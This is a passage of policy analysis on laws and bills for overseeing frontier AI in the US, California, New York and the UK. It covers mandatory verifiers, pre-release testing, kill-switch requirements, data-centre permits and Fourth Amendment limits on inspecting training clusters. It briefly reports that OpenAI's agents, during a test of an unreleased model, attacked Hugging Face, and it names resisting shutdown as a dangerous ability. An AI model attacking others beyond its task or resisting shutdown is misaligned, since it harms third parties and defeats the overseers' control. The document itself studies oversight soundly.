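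SB 53 covers internal deployment more directly than the European rules, but only by requiring information. A developer can send its quarterly summary and legally use a risky model the next day if its framework allows that. SB 53 gives California officials no right to enter a cluster or test a model. Ziosi says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and regards the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, which would make the lack of an approval power deliberate.

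New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That department already has experience licensing and examining banks, which California's emergency services office lacks. Neither RAISE nor Illinois's law, SB 315, has so far led to inspections like those at a nuclear plant.

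### Voluntary arrangements in Washington and London

Executive Order 14409, from early June 2026, invites companies to submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The law firm adds that the executive branch could later impose some kind of compulsory review. Testing under CAISSI's agreements is also voluntary. But after officials withdrew Anthropic's Fable that June, developers could hardly be sure that declining a test would have no consequences.

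The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord that September. The Associated Press reports that it leaves room for future regulation, though President Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord covers both a major chip supplier, Nvidia, and five model developers that are its customers, but it gives officials no right of access to any of them.

AI companies have also proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. According to King & Spalding, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI body could expel a developer but could not stop the developer from training models.

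Britain's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement, and no British statute entitles it to a model that a developer prefers to withhold.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they had registered with the Commerce Department and paid a fee. Registration would be mandatory, like a licence, but developers would only have to provide their name, offices, owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without registration would be $10,000 a day.

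Unusually, the bill would have Commerce license the inspectors, called independent verification organisations, rather than the models. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications, and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. Officials could license the applicant only if they found every part of the plan adequate.

A developer would have to hire one of these verifiers if it and its affiliates together had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The verifier could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and its work would cover internal use as well as release. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier's report would have to describe any significant limit on its access. OpenAI's pilot agreements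 give assessors much less access.

The verifier would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to propose a plan for fixing any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

The bill's standard would be hard to apply. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one of several specified ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. Verifiers might disagree about how much weight to give a benefit such as a possible new cancer drug. Because each verifier proposes its own methods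 when applying for a license, two verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same model while both follow their plans.

Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers. To discourage leniency, the bill would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. To sue a verifier, however, injured people would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious physical injury.

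These inspections would take time to begin. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of December 2027. If the first suitable verifier got its licence three months later, existing developers would have until the end of March 2029 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until that September.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that a provisional order would last 45 days. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify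 the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that the developer had lost control of a model, so the report would have been due around 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The Secretary could have issued an emergency order during the attack only if someone had known about it. Even then, the Secretary would have needed to show a risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in alone might not have posed one.

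The emergency power would also limit the government. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat what they did with Fable on those grounds, officials would need written findings and would have to go before a judge.

### Bills that require testing or a means of shutdown

Under Senator Mark Warner's bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A board based at NIST would decide which tests identify a covered model, so coverage would depend on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute.

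King & Spalding calls this a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. If the NSA found on day 20 that the model could disable a power grid, it could give the company guidance, but the company could still release the model. The bill has no provision for tests that are unfinished after 21 days or for disagreements between the NSA and the company about a result. A developer that withheld access would face a court-imposed fine of at least $100,000 a day once the model was on sale. For a company just large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, with revenue of about $4.6 million a day, the minimum fine would be about 2 per cent of revenue.

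The 21 days would be most useful for protecting others, because the government could warn utilities and software companies about weaknesses the model had found. However, the rule would create a second copy of the weights that spies could steal. It would not apply to a model that its developer used only internally.

A 2025 bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would assign the testing to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories for nuclear weapons. It would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with the testing programme and its demands for information, including details of training and model architecture. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum.

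According to Congress Docket, the department would conduct classified tests, including attempts to break the model's safeguards, and send developers formal reports on the risks. It would also develop containment methods and draft options for future oversight. The bill does not give the department a veto over a model that performs alarmingly if its developer has cooperated. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that the department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would end after seven years. That would give officials several years of test results before Congress decided whether to add a veto, unless a disaster led it to decide sooner.

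The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, focuses more on stopping AI systems than on testing them. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and would have to report incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

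The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's definitions might exclude that attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill would cover only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that the company offers to others. A system would also need to have cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in revenue the previous year, so a new model with no sales history could be exempt when it is most dangerous.

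Until a member of Congress introduces them, Anthropic's proposed rules have no more legal standing than any other policy paper.

### Permits in the superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) is the bill that comes closest to nuclear-style approval. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. The summary does not mention permits or entry to data centres.

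Wilkins describes both and says the head of the new department would have complete access to a company's digital and physical infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times mentions federal approval only before deployment.

These descriptions are compatible, because if work must stop until an agency has reviewed it, permission to resume is in effect a permit. The difference matters most for training, since a review that applied only to deployment would let a developer start its next run once the pause ended, whereas a permit for the work itself could prevent that run. Of the three, only Wilkins describes a power of access to data centres.

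The threshold is also uncertain. Landes puts it at 10^25 FLOP in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a repost on a news aggregator, while Wilkins says the secretary could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changes. Both could be true if the bill sets a starting figure that the secretary may adjust.

The outright ban in Sanders and Casar's bill is broader than the bill's title suggests. It would cover any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that description. Because the penalties include prison terms of up to 20 years and possible dissolution of the company, developers would want a much more precise test before starting a training run.

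### What data-centre permits cover

American officials can already refuse permission for a training cluster, but for reasons unrelated to AI. A county or city decides whether the land may hold a data centre and whether the building meets its codes. Environmental agencies issue permits for generator emissions and wastewater. The local utility must agree to connect the site to the grid. Any of these bodies can delay a project for months, and inspectors can return to check that permit conditions are met.

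In July 2025, the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines at the Memphis site where it trains its Grok models. The company had already been running turbines there, and residents had complained about air pollution. The department could limit the turbines' emissions but had no authority over the training run they powered.

Most new proposals on data centres cover the same subjects. A separate Warner bill would require sites that can draw 25 megawatts or more to disclose their water and electricity use, whether or not they run AI. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from higher electricity costs. Landes says electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure were behind most of that month's ballot measures, and counts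 about 33 successful restrictions, fewer than the 40-plus measures Crowell & Moring reports.

The Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, demand written answers, conduct inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would use these powers to verify reports on water, energy, emissions, noise, wages, subsidies and similar matters, so inspectors would have no reason to examine training logs.

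A legislature could still build on these permits. A county that already reviews drawings could require proof that the site had passed a federal security review, as it might require a certificate from a fire engineer. The county would not have to judge AI safety itself. A developer that rented space in an existing data centre would need a separate check.

### Entering without a warrant

A US law that sent inspectors into training clusters would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), began in 1975, when a federal workplace-safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, and its owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, even though Congress had authorised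 such inspections.

The decision left inspection warrants fairly easy to get. An agency can obtain one without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting a certain share of firms in an industry each year. A regulator that visited every frontier cluster on a published schedule could probably meet this test, and it could request the warrant without first telling the operator.

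Closely regulated industries have less protection against warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard because New York closely regulated businesses that dismantle cars. Such a search is lawful if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, if unannounced inspections are necessary, and if the law takes the place of a warrant by notifying owners that inspections will happen and limiting inspectors' discretion over their time, place and scope.

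The Court later made clear that this exception is narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the rule 5–4. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It declined to add hotels because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Hotel owners must therefore have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

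AI developers could argue that they are more like hotels, since the government has never regulated them closely. They could say that ordinary business laws did not make hotels a closely regulated industry, so a few reporting duties should not make AI one. The government's best reply comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines. The Court said that a long history of regulation could not be the only test, because a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, would then be exempt simply for being new.

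A detailed licensing law for frontier training, with findings about the danger, would therefore have a reasonable chance of passing the test, depending largely on its wording. A law that let inspectors check the chip inventory, network isolation and agent logs at a licensed cluster would give them a defined task. The complete access that Wilkins describes and the Moratorium Act's bare permission for "conducting inspections" would be harder to defend, and courts might require a warrant for either.

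The FRONTIER Act sends private verifiers instead of officials, but this may not avoid the Fourth Amendment problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways because the government had done so much to encourage them. A developer could argue that a verifier with a federal licence and a legal right to its records was also acting for the government. The bill does allow some review, because the attorney general must go to court to collect a penalty. But the penalty could grow by $1 million for each day the developer refused, which would make objecting expensive.

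When a developer rents a cluster, the cloud operator could let an inspector into the building and show her its own records, but a court might still hold that the operator could not consent to an inspection of the developer's files. A law could solve this by requiring both companies to accept inspection as a condition of a large training run.

The practical drawback of needing a warrant is usually delay. A few hours matter little for counting chips, but logs and running agents can change in minutes. Congress could require operators to keep records that nobody can alter, so that the evidence would still exist when the warrant arrived. Courts also allow entry without a warrant in an emergency, which might include an ongoing attack by agents on other companies.

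### What lapses in January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill described here will lapse unless it has become law by then. Members can reintroduce the same text, but it will have a new number and must go back through committee. The end of the Congress does not affect SB 53, the EU AI Act, the executive order or the accord.

Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the deadline. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in time without changes. The FRONTIER Act will probably return in a different version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's main Democratic supporter, is revising it and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help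 build their successors.

Democrats will control the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House on their own, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if every member voted. A compulsory approval scheme would therefore need considerable Republican support. Some Republicans already support testing and incident reporting, as the Hawley-Blumenthal and FRONTIER bills show.

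Sponsors also disagree about how far federal law should override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and Rep. Trahan's office says it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan now proposes to override only weaker state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu says he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding the federal standard. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and any of them could copy California's law or add the inspection power it lacks.
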